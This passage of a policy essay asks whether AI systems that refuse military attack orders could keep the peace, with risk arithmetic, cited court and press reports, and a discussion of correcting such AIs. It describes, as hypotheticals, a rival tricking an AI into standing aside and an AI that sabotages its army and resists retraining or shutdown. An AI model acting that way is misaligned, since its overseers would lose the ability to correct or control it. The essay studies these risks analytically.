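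They think none of these measures would be enough alone, but several together might be. Reassurance is hardest if B is very confident that A will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Reassuring B may then take both a great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They consider it more realistic that B would be unsure whether A will gain such an advantage and whether A would want to use it.

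Suppose B sees a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A would be the one to get it if so, and a 70% chance that A would then trample B. B's total risk is about 25%, which is above the 20% threshold at which it attacks. If A's restraint lowers the last figure to 50%, the total falls to 18%, and B waits. A's restraint has then prevented a war, even though B still sees a 50% chance that A would use the advantage to trample it.

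The measures also need to last only until B catches up or finds another way to protect itself. But they could backfire. If A announces strict rules for AI weapons, B may conclude that A is close to having such weapons.

### Could refusal keep the peace?

Refusals are weak protection against a government that has months to prepare for a war, since A's defence ministry can retrain its AIs or, like the Pentagon, change its supplier. They are more useful against a sudden order from one person. President Palmer would probably need engineers to retrain the military's AIs, and they might leak the plan or refuse to help. If a court or a parliamentary committee also had to approve any retraining, she would have to deceive or persuade more people.

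B might doubt that A's AIs would refuse to attack, even if they reliably would. At a hearing in the Anthropic case, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the Pentagon can't be sure what its own supplier's AI will do, a rival with less access will be even less sure. A company's rules may not reassure B either. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the American military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. But B doesn't need certainty, as the example of the 25% and 18% risks shows. And if A's AIs did refuse to attack B, they would prevent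 the attack even if B had never believed they would refuse.

Some governments will fear losing to a rival whose AIs obey every order. *Law-Following AI* accepts that every limit on obedience is a "tax on the principal's goals". How much a limit hurts the principal depends on what the AI refuses to do. In the earlier example where A held only 40 of the province's 100 units, A could expect 50 from a war, so it could threaten to fight unless B gave it more. If A's AIs refuse to attack, A loses that threat and is left with 40. B already has 60 and could expect only 30 from a war, so it has no reason to attack as long as A's AIs will defend the province.

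AIs that refuse to attack might also fail to defend their own country. If B tricked A's AIs into treating A as the aggressor, they would stand aside and B would gain the whole province, worth 90 after losses of 10. B would attack if it thought the trick had more than a 50% chance of working. If B started with only 35 of the 100, a chance of just over 8% would be enough. A country whose AIs refuse to attack therefore needs to be very sure that they will defend it, especially if its rival is unhappy with the present division.

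An AI that can overrule its principals may also be harder to correct. Suppose A's AI wrongly concludes that defending the province is aggression. If it only declines to help and explains why, A's engineers can retrain it or switch it off. If it sabotages the army and resists retraining, A has lost control of it. An AI with bad values could also use sabotage and resist retraining. Developers can reduce this danger by building AIs that refuse openly but never deceive their principals or prevent them from retraining the AI or switching it off.

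An AI that accepts every correction will also let a warlike government retrain it to attack. Country A could allow retraining only when its president, parliament and highest court all agreed. The president alone could not remove the AI's objections. The country could still correct a mistake, though perhaps not in the few hours an invasion might allow. If all three wanted a war, they could still retrain the AI to fight it.
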